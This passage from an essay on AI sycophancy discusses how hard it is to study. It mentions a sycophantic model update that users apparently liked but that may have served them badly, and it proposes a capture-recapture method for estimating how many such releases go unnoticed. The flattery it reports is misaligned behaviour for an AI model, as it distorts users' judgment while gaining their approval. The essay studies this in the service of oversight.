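Companies hold most of the data that could settle these questions. Anthropic published the instructions for its classifiers so that others could repeat the analysis, but only another AI company has millions of conversations to run them on. OpenAI said its A/B results for the April update were positive but didn't publish the numbers, so outsiders can't check how much users preferred the sycophantic version, or whether the users who liked it most were the ones it served worst.

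Even researchers with access to every conversation would lack a control group, and people who ask an assistant about quitting their jobs may be unhappier at work than people who don't. But companies already assign users to different versions at random in A/B tests, so with little extra effort they could compare the versions' lasting effects by surveying the same users again months later.

Unnoticed failures are harder to study because the only known cases of hollow satisfaction are those somebody detected. If the public caught one crude update and missed nine subtle ones, the record would show only one case, quickly corrected. Biologists face a similar problem when they count animals they can't see, and their method could be adapted. Suppose two teams independently examine the same set of model releases. The first finds ten that shifted users' judgment and the second finds eight, with four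 on both lists. The second team therefore found 40% of the first team's releases. If it also found 40% of all such releases, there were 20 in total, and both teams missed six.

That estimate would probably be too low, because if one team misses a subtle case, the other is likely to miss it too. It would be more accurate if the teams used different kinds of evidence, such as if one read conversations and the other followed users' lives.
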